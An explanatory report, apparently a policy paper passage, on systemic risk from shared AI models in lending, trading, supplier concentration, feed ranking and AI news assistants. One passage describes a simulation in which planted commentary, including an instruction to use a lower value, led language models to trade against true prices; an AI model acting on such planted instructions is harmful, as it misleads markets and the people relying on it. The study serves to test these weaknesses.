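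However, the models nearly always recognised a test when its purpose was obvious, so finding no bias in a test may not mean there is none in ordinary work. The audit also found that models favoured whichever candidate came first in a list, and this effect was as large as any demographic effect it measured. A lender that asks a language model to compare ten applications could treat the tenth unfairly even with every name removed. The lender should have the model assess each application separately, or at least repeat the comparison in a different order.

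### When many lenders use one model

Someone wrongly refused by one lender can try another, but this helps only if the second lender doesn't make the same mistake. If five lenders each refuse 30 per cent of 100,000 applicants, all five refuse the same 30,000 people when they share a model and a threshold, compared with 243 people (0.3⁵, or 0.24 per cent) when their refusals are independent.

Neither figure is realistic. Competent lenders should agree about many applicants, because some people really are unlikely to repay. Suppose a quarter of applicants have weak files, and each lender refuses 90 per cent of them and 10 per cent of everyone else. Each lender still refuses 30 per cent overall, but all five refuse about 14.8 per cent of applicants, even if they otherwise decide independently. So a large overlap is not evidence of a shared mistake. The people to worry about are those who would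 have repaid but are refused by every lender.

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) measures this kind of overlap by dividing the rate at which all systems fail the same person by the rate expected if they failed independently. In the five-lender example, a shared model would raise the rate from 0.24 to 30 per cent, a ratio of about 123. The paper did not test real lenders' decisions, but on standard fairness datasets, systems trained on the same data reliably failed the same people more often. The effect was generally stronger for individuals than for demographic groups, so an audit that only compares groups could miss it. Results were mixed for systems built on a shared foundation model (a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks) and depended on how developers adapted it.

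Sharing an algorithm can also reduce the overall quality of decisions. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves this for a simple model of hiring. Two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They choose in random order, and each takes the candidate it ranks highest among those remaining. Each firm can rank candidates with its own evaluator, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or with a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking.

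A small case of their model, with three candidates worth 2, 1 and 0, shows how the result arises. Each human evaluator ranks the best candidate first 57 per cent of the time, and the algorithm does so 60 per cent of the time. A firm gains by switching to the algorithm whatever its rival does. But if both firms use it and it ranks the best candidate last, neither hires that candidate, whereas with separate evaluators one of them still might. Both firms miss the best candidate 12.5 per cent of the time when they share the algorithm, compared with 11.6 per cent when they use separate evaluators. The average total value of the two hires falls from 2.483 with separate evaluators to 2.477 with the algorithm.

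That loss is tiny, and the theorem doesn't imply a large one. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, the loss is about 4 per cent. The result also holds only for some kinds of ranking error. Under one standard model of these errors, sharing a ranking makes no difference, and under another, with 15 candidates, a firm can do better by using the same ranking as its competitor. If the algorithm is much more accurate than the evaluators, both firms gain from sharing it.

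Later work is fairly reassuring about the total loss. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the loss in a related hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that the loss stays modest if firms can choose whether to share a system, and that a shared system could match or beat separate ones by combining all the information they would have used.

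Credit also differs from this hiring model because a lender can approve many applicants, so it need not take the second name on a shared list. The concern that carries over most directly is that a good borrower whom a shared model misjudges may find no lender, even if the average decision is excellent.

Lenders that share a model can still make different decisions, because they hold different data on their existing customers, accept different amounts of risk and set different thresholds. A lender whose limit is 10 per cent would refuse an applicant with a predicted default rate of 12 per cent, while one whose limit is 15 per cent could accept them. These differences don't help an applicant whom the shared model wrongly puts at 40 per cent, which is above both limits.

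Lenders relied on common bureau scores long before machine learning, and Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's grid applies the same two inputs across much of the US mortgage market. The relevant comparison is therefore between today's overlap in refusals and the overlap under the older scores. Refusals could become more varied if each lender replaces a common score with a boosted model trained on its own customers, or more alike if they all buy the same supplier's model. I know of no theoretical reason to expect the same outcome everywhere.

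### Measuring the overlap of refusals

Existing records don't show whether people refused by one lender are also refused by others. Credit bureaus can see that a lender checked someone's file and that no new account followed, but the applicant may have turned the offer down. US mortgage data include refusals and the reasons for them, but the public version has no identifier to link the applications one person made to different lenders. Lenders seldom know whether the applicants they refused got credit elsewhere.

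A regulator could ask lenders for each application's date, product, score, threshold, decision and reasons, with a coded identifier that is the same for each person across lenders. It could then count the people who applied to several lenders and were refused by all of them. The count would miss anyone who gave up after the first refusal, and people who keep applying are probably not typical.

The regulator could run several lenders' models on the same sample of past applications, including those from people who applied only once. Applying each lender's approval threshold in turn would show how much of the variation in decisions comes from the models and how much from the lenders' appetite for risk. Running the older credit bureau score on the same sample would show whether machine learning had increased the overlap in lenders' decisions.

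Lenders would still need to find out which refusals were mistakes. Some refused applicants will have borrowed from a lender outside the group, and whether they repaid is a clue, although that lender may have known something the others did not. A better test is for lenders to approve a small random sample of applicants just below their thresholds and record who repays. Some of those loans will fail, and borrowers who default could end up worse off than if they had been refused, so the loans should be small. The test would also reveal little about an applicant whom every model wrongly puts at 40 per cent, unless a lender also approved a few people that far below the threshold.

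## Financial markets and their shared suppliers

Lenders that share a credit model may refuse the same borrowers. Trading firms whose models act alike buy and sell at the same moment, which moves the price for everyone, including investors who use no AI. A system-wide problem can also start when many firms lose the same supplier at once. A supervisor who examines each firm separately may find it sound, because its model is accurate and its supplier rarely fails.

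### Why mistakes stop cancelling out

Suppose n firms trade the same share. Part of each firm's order responds to real information about what the company is worth. The rest comes from other things, such as overreacting to a headline. Let σ be the standard deviation of this second part, the same at every firm, and let ρ be its correlation between any two firms. To find the variance of the average, we add up n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ², then divide by n²:

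variance of the average order = σ²[1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ]

The square root gives the standard deviation:

| Correlation between firms (ρ) | 20 firms | 1,000 firms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22σ | 0.03σ |
| 0.3 | 0.58σ | 0.55σ |
| 0.6 | 0.79σ | 0.77σ |

If the firms' mistakes are unrelated, they mostly cancel out, and more so as more firms join. But if the mistakes have a correlation of 0.6, twenty firms cancel them no better than 1.6 independent firms would, and adding another 980 firms hardly helps.

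Firms acting alike does no harm when they are right. If they all buy because a company's profits have risen, the price reaches its proper level sooner.

### Fast errors before language models

Markets had trouble with automated trading long before language models. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by several per cent within minutes and recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. One investor's program was selling futures contracts at a pace tied to trading volume, whatever the price. Other programs rapidly traded the contracts with one another, which raised the volume and made the first program sell faster. In August 2012 the broker Knight Capital installed new software on all but one of its trading servers. Old code on the remaining server made millions of unintended trades, and the firm lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes.

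Both were failures of rule-based automation, so they are weak evidence of how AI traders would behave, but they show how little time people have to step in. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, note that flash crashes have so far done limited damage, because prices recovered quickly and only a few institutions suffered. They worry that AI could bring the same speed to parts of finance beyond high-frequency trading.

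### Do language models follow the crowd?

Economists call it herding when investors disregard their own information and copy others. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025), two economists at the US Federal Reserve, tested language models for herding by repeating a 2009 experiment that was originally run on 32 finance professionals in London.

In the experiment, an asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Eight traders take turns. The price starts at 50 and moves after each trade. Each trader sees what earlier traders did and receives a private signal that is right 70 per cent of the time. Hansen and Lee gave the same task to four models from Anthropic, Meta and Amazon and averaged the results.

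In the basic version, the models followed their own signal in 61 per cent of decisions, compared with 46 per cent for the professionals. In a second version, where traders could not be sure there was any news, the figures were 97 and 51 per cent. The models disregarded their signal because of earlier trading in at most 9 per cent of decisions, compared with about 20 per cent for people. When the models did so, they traded against the crowd.

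This was partly a mistake. In one round, most of the earlier traders had sold and the price had dropped to 15.52. A model with a bad signal reasoned that the asset had a 30 per cent chance of being worth 100, so it was worth 30 and looked cheap. But the price already reflected the other traders' bad signals. It implied a 15.52 per cent chance, which one more bad signal lowers to about 7 per cent, so the model should have sold.

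Trivial details could also disrupt the models' decisions. When Hansen and Lee used red for good news and green for bad, the models made very few rational choices. Newer models have since replaced all four and may reason better about other people's trades.

*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) reports a similar pattern in another set of experimental markets. The models relied more than people on what the asset was worth, varied less in their strategies, and did not produce the large bubbles that human traders do.

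This is good news about bubbles, but it leaves open whether AI traders would act alike. Hansen and Lee gave each trader a separate signal, so two models that ignored each other could easily make different trades. In a real market, both might read the same news story, and if they also reason the same way, they will place the same order without copying each other. Hansen and Lee say they did not study the effects of many firms using similar models.

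### When the models read the same news

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models 64 scenarios that varied the gap between an asset's price and its true value, the recent trend, the volatility and the views of analysts. They removed the part of each model's orders that the price gap explained, then compared what was left across models.

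Adding more models could not cancel about half of the remaining variance, which corresponds to a ρ of nearly 0.5 in the formula above. More capable models behaved more alike. Two models from the same company were not significantly more alike than two from different companies. If that holds up, a bank that switches to a supplier its rivals don't use gains protection against outages but may still trade as they do.

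The 21 pairs provide less evidence than 21 independent pairs would, because they came from only seven models, each in six pairs. The remainder after removing the price gap also wasn't all error, since a sensible trader might respond to an analyst's warning, and better models may agree more because they notice the same real information.

Ross and colleagues then tested three language models, one at a time, in a simulated market alongside traders who bought and sold at random. The asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. The price followed the true value more closely when language models made up a larger share of the traders.

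The result reversed when every agent received eight pieces of commentary each round claiming that the displayed value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. An agent that sees a true value of 120 and reduces it by a quarter to 90 will sell at a price of 100, when it should buy. In a market made up only of language models, the average gap between price and true value grew to five to seven times the baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42 per cent of the time, so its orders on balance pushed the price away from the true value.

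The conditions in this test were rather extreme. Every agent saw all of the commentary, which included an instruction to use the lower value, and nobody in the market had reason to doubt it. In a real market, some investors would presumably buy the underpriced shares. But the test shows that a model that trades well on accurate information can trade badly alongside identical copies when the information is false. A firm that tested its model only on accurate data would not discover this.

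Few firms let language models trade by themselves yet. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report July 2026* (2026), trading firms use AI that is more autonomous mainly for research, coding, surveillance and other lower-risk tasks. But if analysts at several firms ask similar models what a piece of news means, the firms' orders could become correlated even if a person places each order.

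### Five ways for trouble to spread

Cecchetti and colleagues wrote for the advisory scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for threats to the EU's financial system as a whole. They identify five sources of systemic risk and ask how AI could worsen each:

| Source | How it causes trouble | How AI could make it worse |
|---|---|---|
| Liquidity mismatch | A bank owes depositors money on demand but has lent it out for years | Investors discover that many positions rest on a false AI output and rush to sell |
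| Common exposure | Many institutions bear the same risk | Similar models recommend similar positions, or all underestimate an event missing from past data |
| Interconnectedness | One institution's losses spread to others | Many institutions connect to the same few AI suppliers |
| Lack of substitutes | Few suppliers provide a critical service | A court ruling makes one supplier's model unusable and replacing it is expensive |
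| Leverage | Borrowers who lose money have to sell, which lowers prices further | Models react to a shock faster and in the same direction |

They list eleven features of present-day AI that could add to these five risks. The difficulty of monitoring AI adds to all five, while concentration among suppliers and similarity among models each add to four. The others are excessive trust, speed, concealment, malicious use, false outputs, dependence on past data, unsettled law and the difficulty of explaining what a model does.

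These counts do not measure danger. As Cecchetti and colleagues point out, a feature that adds to two sources could do more harm than one that adds to four. The five sources existed before AI, and firms already tended to think alike. Risk managers learn the same theory from the same textbooks, and four suppliers already have more than half the market for financial risk management systems. Nobody has shown that real trading firms' decisions are more alike with AI than they were with the older software, which is the same test that applies to credit scores.

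Cecchetti and colleagues think existing tools for containing systemic risk are broadly adequate but need refinements, such as stronger circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far. These tools apply to banks and markets, but the EU authorities that use them cannot regulate AI suppliers, which are not financial institutions and are mostly based outside the EU.

### Losing the same supplier

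Suppose 20 banks each use a different AI supplier, and each supplier is unavailable on one day in 1,000. Three or more banks would lose their supplier on the same day about once in 2,400 years. If all 20 use one supplier that is unavailable equally often, they all lose it together about once every 2.7 years. Each bank still loses its supplier on one day in 1,000, so it could not detect the change from its own records.

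A shared supplier may well be more reliable than 20 small ones. If it failed a tenth as often, the banks would have far fewer days of disruption in total, but every failure would affect all 20 at once. A customer who can't pay from an account at one bank can normally use another bank, but couldn't do so during one of these failures.

In July 2024, a faulty update to software from the security company CrowdStrike disabled millions of Windows computers. Technicians had to repair each one by hand, so even firms that knew what was wrong needed time to recover.

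The best published figures on concentration among AI suppliers to UK finance come from the 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA. The top three cloud providers received 73 per cent of firms' mentions of cloud providers. The equivalent shares were 44 per cent for model providers and 33 per cent for data providers. Counting mentions gives a supplier of one minor tool the same weight as one that runs a bank's fraud checks. The 2026 survey's overall share for outside suppliers does not show how many systems come from the same supplier.

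The figure for models probably understates how much firms depend on the same companies. Three banks could buy models from three different developers that all rent computers from one cloud provider, and a single fault at that provider could stop all three models.

AI may also make simultaneous outages more likely by finding so many flaws in everybody's software. The Bank of England cites Mozilla, which fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, about 20 times its normal rate. Fixing flaws makes software safer, but each fix is another update that can go wrong, as CrowdStrike's did. If banks come to rely on a handful of AI developers to find and fix these flaws, those developers become shared suppliers too.

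### What supervisors can now require

Financial regulators traditionally had to deal with a supplier through the banks that used it. Under the UK's critical third parties regime, the Treasury can designate a supplier if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England and the FCA can then set rules for the services it provides to financial firms. They can require the supplier to provide information, test how it would cope with disruption and report serious incidents. As a last resort, they can restrict what it sells to the sector. The firms remain responsible for their own arrangements.

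Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle came under this oversight on 13 July 2026. All four are cloud providers, and no specialist AI developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, is on the list. This is defensible as a first step, because many firms reach AI models through these clouds and run much else on them too. But a bank that uses Anthropic's model through Amazon also depends on Anthropic, which the oversight doesn't cover. If Anthropic withdraws the model or makes it worse, the bank can be disrupted even while Amazon's cloud is working normally.

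The EU acted first and covered a wider range of suppliers. Under its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the European financial supervisors designated 19 critical technology suppliers in November 2025. The list includes the large cloud groups, the data company Bloomberg and the consultancy Accenture. The supervisors can inspect these suppliers and make recommendations. If a supplier doesn't follow them, national authorities can ultimately tell financial firms to stop using it.

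That power is weakest against the suppliers that the most banks depend on. If half of a country's banks use one supplier, ordering them to leave it would cause the disruption that the law is meant to prevent. Both regimes probably do more good through information and testing than through the threat of a ban. Neither addresses models that act alike, because a supplier can meet every resilience requirement while its customers all sell the same shares.

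### The "wait and see" dispute

The House of Commons Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England of taking a "wait and see" approach to AI. The committee asked for stress tests designed around AI, and asked the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud suppliers by the end of 2026.

Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the charge on 1 April. Her letter, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), describes surveys, roundtables, guidance on managing models and a consortium with industry. She wrote that firms did not yet appear to use advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole system, but that the risk was likely to grow, perhaps rapidly.

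The Bank had clearly been studying the subject for years, and strict rules for agents that hardly any firm used would have been premature. But most of what the letter describes is monitoring, which is compatible with waiting. The Committee's complaint about suppliers was stronger, since the Treasury had designated none more than a year after the regime began. The four cloud groups came under oversight about three months after the letter, within the Committee's deadline, but the Committee had asked for AI suppliers as well.

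By the summer, Breeden was more open to new rules. In her 30 June speech, *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) said existing regulations "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and doubted that a person could realistically approve everything an agent does. Seers, in the Reuters report *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, called this a potential shift after the Bank had insisted for years that existing frameworks were sufficient.

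One measure Breeden raised was a kill switch that would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. It would have to act within seconds to be useful in an event like the flash crash. It would remove the AI traders' buy orders along with their sell orders, so in a market where they did most of the trading, people who needed to sell might find no buyers until somebody turned the AI traders back on.

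### What the Bank's tests have shown

The Bank of England is running three kinds of exercise that involve AI scenarios. One looks at AI's effects on the economy. Bloomberg Law's *Bank of England to Scenario Plan an AI Shock* (2026) reported in March that the exercise would cover mass job losses and business failures, and that the Bank might add the resulting loan defaults to its stress tests of banks. Those tests would then show whether banks could survive defaults caused by AI, even if the banks use no AI themselves.

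The second concerns cyberattacks and outages. The Bank's July report describes three possible futures:

- In the best case, defenders use AI well enough to keep the number of unfixed flaws stable, but firms face constant pressure to install updates.
- In the middle case, large firms cope, and trouble spreads through smaller shared suppliers, common software, or the energy and telecoms networks.
- In the worst case, attackers get hold of powerful models quickly, unfixed flaws pile up, and several firms fail at once, possibly disrupting payments and trading.

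The report gives no probabilities or estimated losses for these cases, so they are closer to a plan for a test than to test results. They do suggest where to look first: in the middle case, the weak point is a small supplier that many firms share, and such a supplier may be too obscure for anyone to have considered designating it.

The third exercise tests whether AI traders would herd. In June the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks, announced *Project Logos* (2026) with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The project puts language models in charge of portfolios in a simulated market. According to its outline, the researchers will compare the models with rule-based agents, look for what makes their trades correlated, and test ways to change their behaviour. The Bank of England's July report gave the project's aims but no findings, so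 the Bank still could not answer the Committee's question about AI-driven market shocks from its own tests.

A simulation with standard models would also leave out the different instructions, data and loss limits that could make real firms trade less alike. Supervisors could ask the largest trading firms to run their actual systems, disconnected from the market, on the same imaginary day of bad news, and compare the orders. They should repeat the test with one false story in the news feed, because simulations by Ross and colleagues suggest that similar responses across systems, harmless when the news is accurate, may do a great deal of damage when it is false.

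## How ranking systems distribute news and posts

Trading models and voters both act on the news that reaches them. About a quarter of US adults say social media is their main source of news, according to the Pew Research Center. On the large platforms, a ranking system determines which posts each user sees first, and the newspaper, party or public agency that wrote a post does not control that order.

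### How a feed is made

When somebody opens a feed, the platform's software first gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and others from strangers whose posts appealed to similar users. It then predicts how the user will react to each post, including unwelcome reactions such as reporting it, and adds up the weighted predictions to get a score. Finally, filters remove posts that break the rules or come from blocked accounts, and limit how many posts from one author appear.

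Twitter, now X, published much of its ranking code in 2023. A like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 13.5 and a report −369. A predicted reply therefore counted 27 times as much as a predicted like, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a report cancelled a 74 per cent chance of a like. X has since rebuilt the system, so these values no longer apply.

An invented example shows how much depends on the weights:

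| | Local paper's report on the school budget | Activist's attack on the mayor |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 10% | 4% |
| Chance of a reply | 1% | 3% |
| Score if a reply is worth 2 likes | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Score if a reply is worth 5 likes | 0.15 | 0.19 |

The order reverses once a reply is worth more than three likes. An auditor who checked only whether the model predicts replies accurately would find nothing wrong with either feed.

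### Publishers, parties and agencies

Facebook changed its ranking in January 2018 to favour posts that start conversations between friends and family. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, expected news to fall from about 5 per cent to about 4 per cent of what people saw in the feed. That is a fairly small cut on average, but some publishers lost far more. LittleThings, an American site specialising in uplifting stories, closed the following month and blamed the change for the loss of about three quarters of its organic (unpaid) traffic.

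Political parties noticed too. An internal Facebook document from 2019, later leaked by a whistleblower, describes a Polish party whose social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50 to 80 per cent negative because of the new ranking. A party in that position can keep its reach only by changing what it says.

More recent figures come from X, which offers both an algorithmic feed and a chronological one that shows the newest posts from accounts the user follows. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid participants in 2023 to run a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts from each feed. About 27 of every 100 posts in the chronological feed came from news organisations, compared with 11 in the algorithmic one. The algorithmic feed had more posts from political activists (about 27, compared with 22) and from entertainment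 accounts (52, compared with 42).

The chronological feed favors accounts that post often, so it isn't neutral. A newspaper that posts 60 times a day takes up far more of it than a friend who posts once a week. Some users may be glad to see fewer headlines, but a newspaper that built its audience on one feed would have a serious problem if its readers moved to the other.

Accounts that the researchers classed as official made up roughly 5 per cent of each feed. That is reassuring for public agencies, but their posts also need to arrive on time. A flood warning may get few likes or replies, and it is useless to someone who sees it the next morning.

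A publisher depends on a platform if, without it, the publisher could not reach enough readers to keep its newsroom going. If a ranking change halves the visits a platform sends, a site that gets 60 per cent of its visits from that platform loses 30 per cent of its total, while a site that gets 10 per cent loses 5 per cent. An assessor should calculate this loss for each platform, and count visits lost to AI answers separately because they have a different cause.

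### Three experiments on real feeds

It is harder to establish whether ranking also changes what people think. Users who see more angry posts may have been angrier to begin with, so researchers have to assign feeds at random.

During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, worked with Meta to move consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one. Those users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Their political attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change. Two related experiments, which reduced reshared posts and posts from like-minded sources, did not change attitudes either, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us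 overblown?*

Gauthier and colleagues ran their experiment without X's help. They randomly assigned 4,965 active US users to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in the summer of 2023. About a quarter of them were already using the chronological feed, so the researchers could study the effects of turning the algorithm on as well as off.

Turning the algorithm on shifted people's views in a conservative direction. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. On an index of all the policy and news questions, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect, although three times as many people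 were in that part of the experiment.

The likely reason is that people keep following accounts they discovered through the algorithm, so they still see posts from those accounts after turning it off. Among users who started on the chronological feed, 11.7 per cent of those who switched to the algorithm followed conservative accounts by the end, compared with 8.0 per cent of those who stayed. But people who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ in ways the survey did not measure, such as how much they like to be in control.

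In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested a much more specific change. Their browser extension intercepted each participant's X feed and used a language model to check every political post for eight signs of hostility to opponents or to democratic rules, such as support for partisan violence. Posts with at least four signs counted as hostile. For a week, the extension moved hostile posts down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others, while control groups kept their usual order.

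Participants then rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. The researchers compare this to about three years of change in American attitudes. The comparison makes the result sound more certain than it is, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for the warmer group runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, and the researchers did not check whether the effect lasted. The changes in anger and sadness that people reported while scrolling had faded by the final survey. These figures come from the preprint; the journal *Science* published the study in 2025.

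| | Guess and colleagues | Gauthier and colleagues | Piccardi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform and year | Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | X, 2023 | X, 2024 |
| Participants | More than 20,000 on each platform | 4,965 | 1,256 |
| Length of treatment | Three months | Seven weeks | One week |
| What changed | Algorithm turned off | Algorithm turned on or off | Hostile posts moved down or added |
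| Policy views | No detectable effect | 0.12 standard deviations more conservative when turned on | Not the outcome tested |
| Feelings about the other party | No detectable effect | No detectable effect | About 2 degrees either way |

### Why the results differ

The length of the experiments can't explain the pattern, because the longest found no effect on attitudes, while the shortest found an effect on feelings about the other party, which usually change slowly.

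The change the researchers made probably matters more. Guess and colleagues only turned an algorithm off, and Gauthier and colleagues also found no effect when they did the same. Meta's algorithm may therefore have already influenced people before the experiment began. The result does not prove this, because nobody on Facebook or Instagram was randomly assigned to switch from a chronological feed to an algorithmic one.

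The two X experiments are also more consistent than they first appear. Piccardi and colleagues picked out the posts most likely to make people dislike their opponents. X's own algorithm made a less targeted change, raising political posts of all kinds from about 47 to 50 per cent of the feed. In the later study, hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones, so ranking by engagement may do little to favour them. That would explain why turning on X's algorithm changed opinions about current issues without making people feel colder towards the other party.

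People also use the platforms differently. In 2020 they used Facebook largely to follow friends and family, whereas they go to X for politics. A platform's ranking can also change during an experiment, by accident or because the owner wants it to. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues argued in 2024 that the algorithmic feed in the Meta experiment was not the usual one, because Meta had taken emergency measures against misinformation around the 2020 election.

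### Effects on a whole society

All three experiments compare people who live in the same society, so they can miss effects that ranking has on everyone. Suppose ranking leads every party to post angrier messages, as the Polish team said it did, and this makes everyone 5 degrees colder towards their opponents. Researchers then move half of a sample to a chronological feed. Both halves still see the angrier messages and talk to friends and relatives who have seen them. The researchers would find no difference between the halves, even though ranking had made the whole country colder towards their opponents.

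The length of experiments is another limit. *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA*, a summary from the University of St.Gallen, one researcher's home university, suggests that political identities may take much longer to shift than an experiment of several weeks allows. Neither argument is evidence that large effects exist, but they do mean that a null result for individuals leaves the question about society open. Answering it would take something like using different rankings in different regions for years.

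Other researchers think ranking gets too much of the blame, because people mostly see what they have chosen to see. The X data partly support this view. In the chronological feed, which shows only accounts people chose to follow, conservative posts made up 5.4 per cent of the political content for Democrats and 52.4 per cent for Republicans and independents. The algorithm raised these shares to 9.3 and 54.2 per cent. The 47-point gap between the two groups therefore existed without the algorithm, which narrowed it slightly. Research on Google's search engine and on YouTube has also found little evidence that algorithms trap people in "filter bubbles" of agreeable content.

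However, ranking also influences which accounts people follow. After the experiment, the share of posts from conservative accounts in people's chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher among those who had switched to the algorithm than among those who had not. Choice seems to explain most of which political side people see, but it doesn't explain well why newspapers are missing from their feeds. People followed news outlets just as often with either feed, but the algorithm showed them fewer of the outlets' posts.

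### What outsiders can check in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act sets its strictest rules for platforms and search engines that at least a tenth of the EU's population uses each month. Peers (2026) lists their duties in *Digital Services Act*. The companies must assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including risks to elections and users' mental health, and act to reduce them. They must also pay for independent audits, give researchers access to data, and offer a feed that is not based on profiling the user. The European Commission can fine them up to 6 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover.

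Anyone can test the last of these duties by comparing the two feeds on a phone. The risk assessments and audits are also public, but less informative than one might hope.

A platform writes its own risk assessment and to some extent decides what goes in it. X's three annual reports never assessed Grok, the chatbot built into the service, which users got to produce sexualised images of children (Vergnolle, 2026, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*). Companies also keep changing the format, so readers may not be able to tell whether a risk has grown since last year. Meta merged its Facebook and Instagram assessments this year, which cut the number of pages by 45 per cent, and changed how it ranks risks, according to Scott and Jahangir (2026) in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*.

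Auditors sometimes contradict the companies that pay them. AliExpress rated the risk of fraud on its marketplace as "very low", but its auditor found that it had not shown that its safeguards against illegal and suspected counterfeit products were effective enough. However, many of this year's auditors declined to judge matters that regulators were already investigating. KPMG gave no opinion on how TikTok protects minors. Deloitte left out seven areas at the online shop Shein, which partly concerned how Shein explains its recommendations and lets users change them. The auditors reasonably argue that regulators have better information, but the public then has no audit of the most disputed areas until the investigation ends, which can take years. The Commission opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024, and its inquiry into the visibility of political content was still going in November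 2026, as The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* reports.

The Commission's investigations have come closest to examining the ranking itself. On 6 November 2026 it published a preliminary finding that TikTok's feed can draw people into "rabbit holes" of videos about sadness or body image. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny*, the Commission thinks TikTok gives viewing time more weight than a user's explicit request to see less of something. A teenager who watches a dieting video to the end and then presses "not interested" could therefore get more dieting videos. The Commission suggests that TikTok could stop using viewing time for recommendations. TikTok calls the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", as Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*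 (2026) reports, and can still contest them before the Commission decides.

Researchers have had a harder time getting data. Since October 2025 they have been able to apply to a national regulator, which vets them first, for data that platforms don't publish. *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes an application made on the first day. The two researchers wanted to study how paid influencers and live streams on TikTok had promoted candidates in Romania's 2024 presidential election, whose first round a court annulled. The Irish regulator, which handles TikTok, refused in February 2026. The application failed on five of seven counts, including proof that they were researchers, because they had sent documents that were not in one of the regulator's official languages. They accept much of the blame and warn others to treat an application as a legal procedure.

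By 19 May 2026, regulators had received 49 applications and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The rules on public data have had more effect so far. The Commission's first fine under the Act was against X, partly for failing to give researchers this data, and in July the Commission approved X's plan to comply, as MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reports.

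For now, outsiders learn more about ranking from browser extensions than from the Act. Both X experiments used extensions, and neither needed X's permission. A newspaper or weather service could do something similar by asking a few hundred followers to save both their feeds once a month. The saved feeds would show whether its posts were disappearing from one feed and how old its warnings were when they appeared.

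An extension can't show what the platform changed. To find out, a vetted researcher could ask the platform for a dated log of changes to the ranking weights, along with daily views for a sample of publishers, parties and public agencies. Comparing their reach before and after each change would show who gained and lost, provided the sample included accounts that the change should not have affected. Platforms have to publish catalogues of the data they hold, but under the detailed rules on EUR-Lex, these catalogues do not limit what researchers may request. A platform could still object that the log is a trade secret.

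## AI assistants as a source of news and public information

A ranking system determines which articles people see first, but they still read the articles. An AI assistant writes its own answer from several articles, usually with links that the user can ignore.

### From question to answer

A language model's training ends months before most people use it, so an assistant has to search the web for current news. Miyazaki and Thompson traced this process in *Inside AI's election news diet* (2026), which covers the 18 days before the US midterm elections. Every day they asked five models the same simple question about each of the 35 Senate races, and they recorded more than 15,750 answers.

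The model starts with what it learned in training, such as how Senate elections work, and writes search queries. It reads the pages the search returns, keeps a handful and writes an answer that cites those.

An assistant's first searches determine much of what the voter will learn. Anthropic's Claude searched for polls in 30 per cent of its answers and for the candidates' positions in only 6 per cent. OpenAI's GPT hardly ever searched for polls. About a quarter of GPT's citations were to government websites, while over half of Claude's were to news. Most pairs of models shared less than a tenth of their sources when they answered the same question on the same day. This should make it less likely that every assistant repeats the same mistake, but the real overlap may be larger because one news agency story can appear on many sites.

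An error can enter at any step. The examples below come from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which reports a test that the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran in May and June 2025.

| Step | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling training data | The model's knowledge is out of date | Copilot named Francis as the current pope and gave the date of his death in the same answer |
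| Finding pages | The search returns an old page | Copilot reported that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way, based on a BBC article from 2006 |
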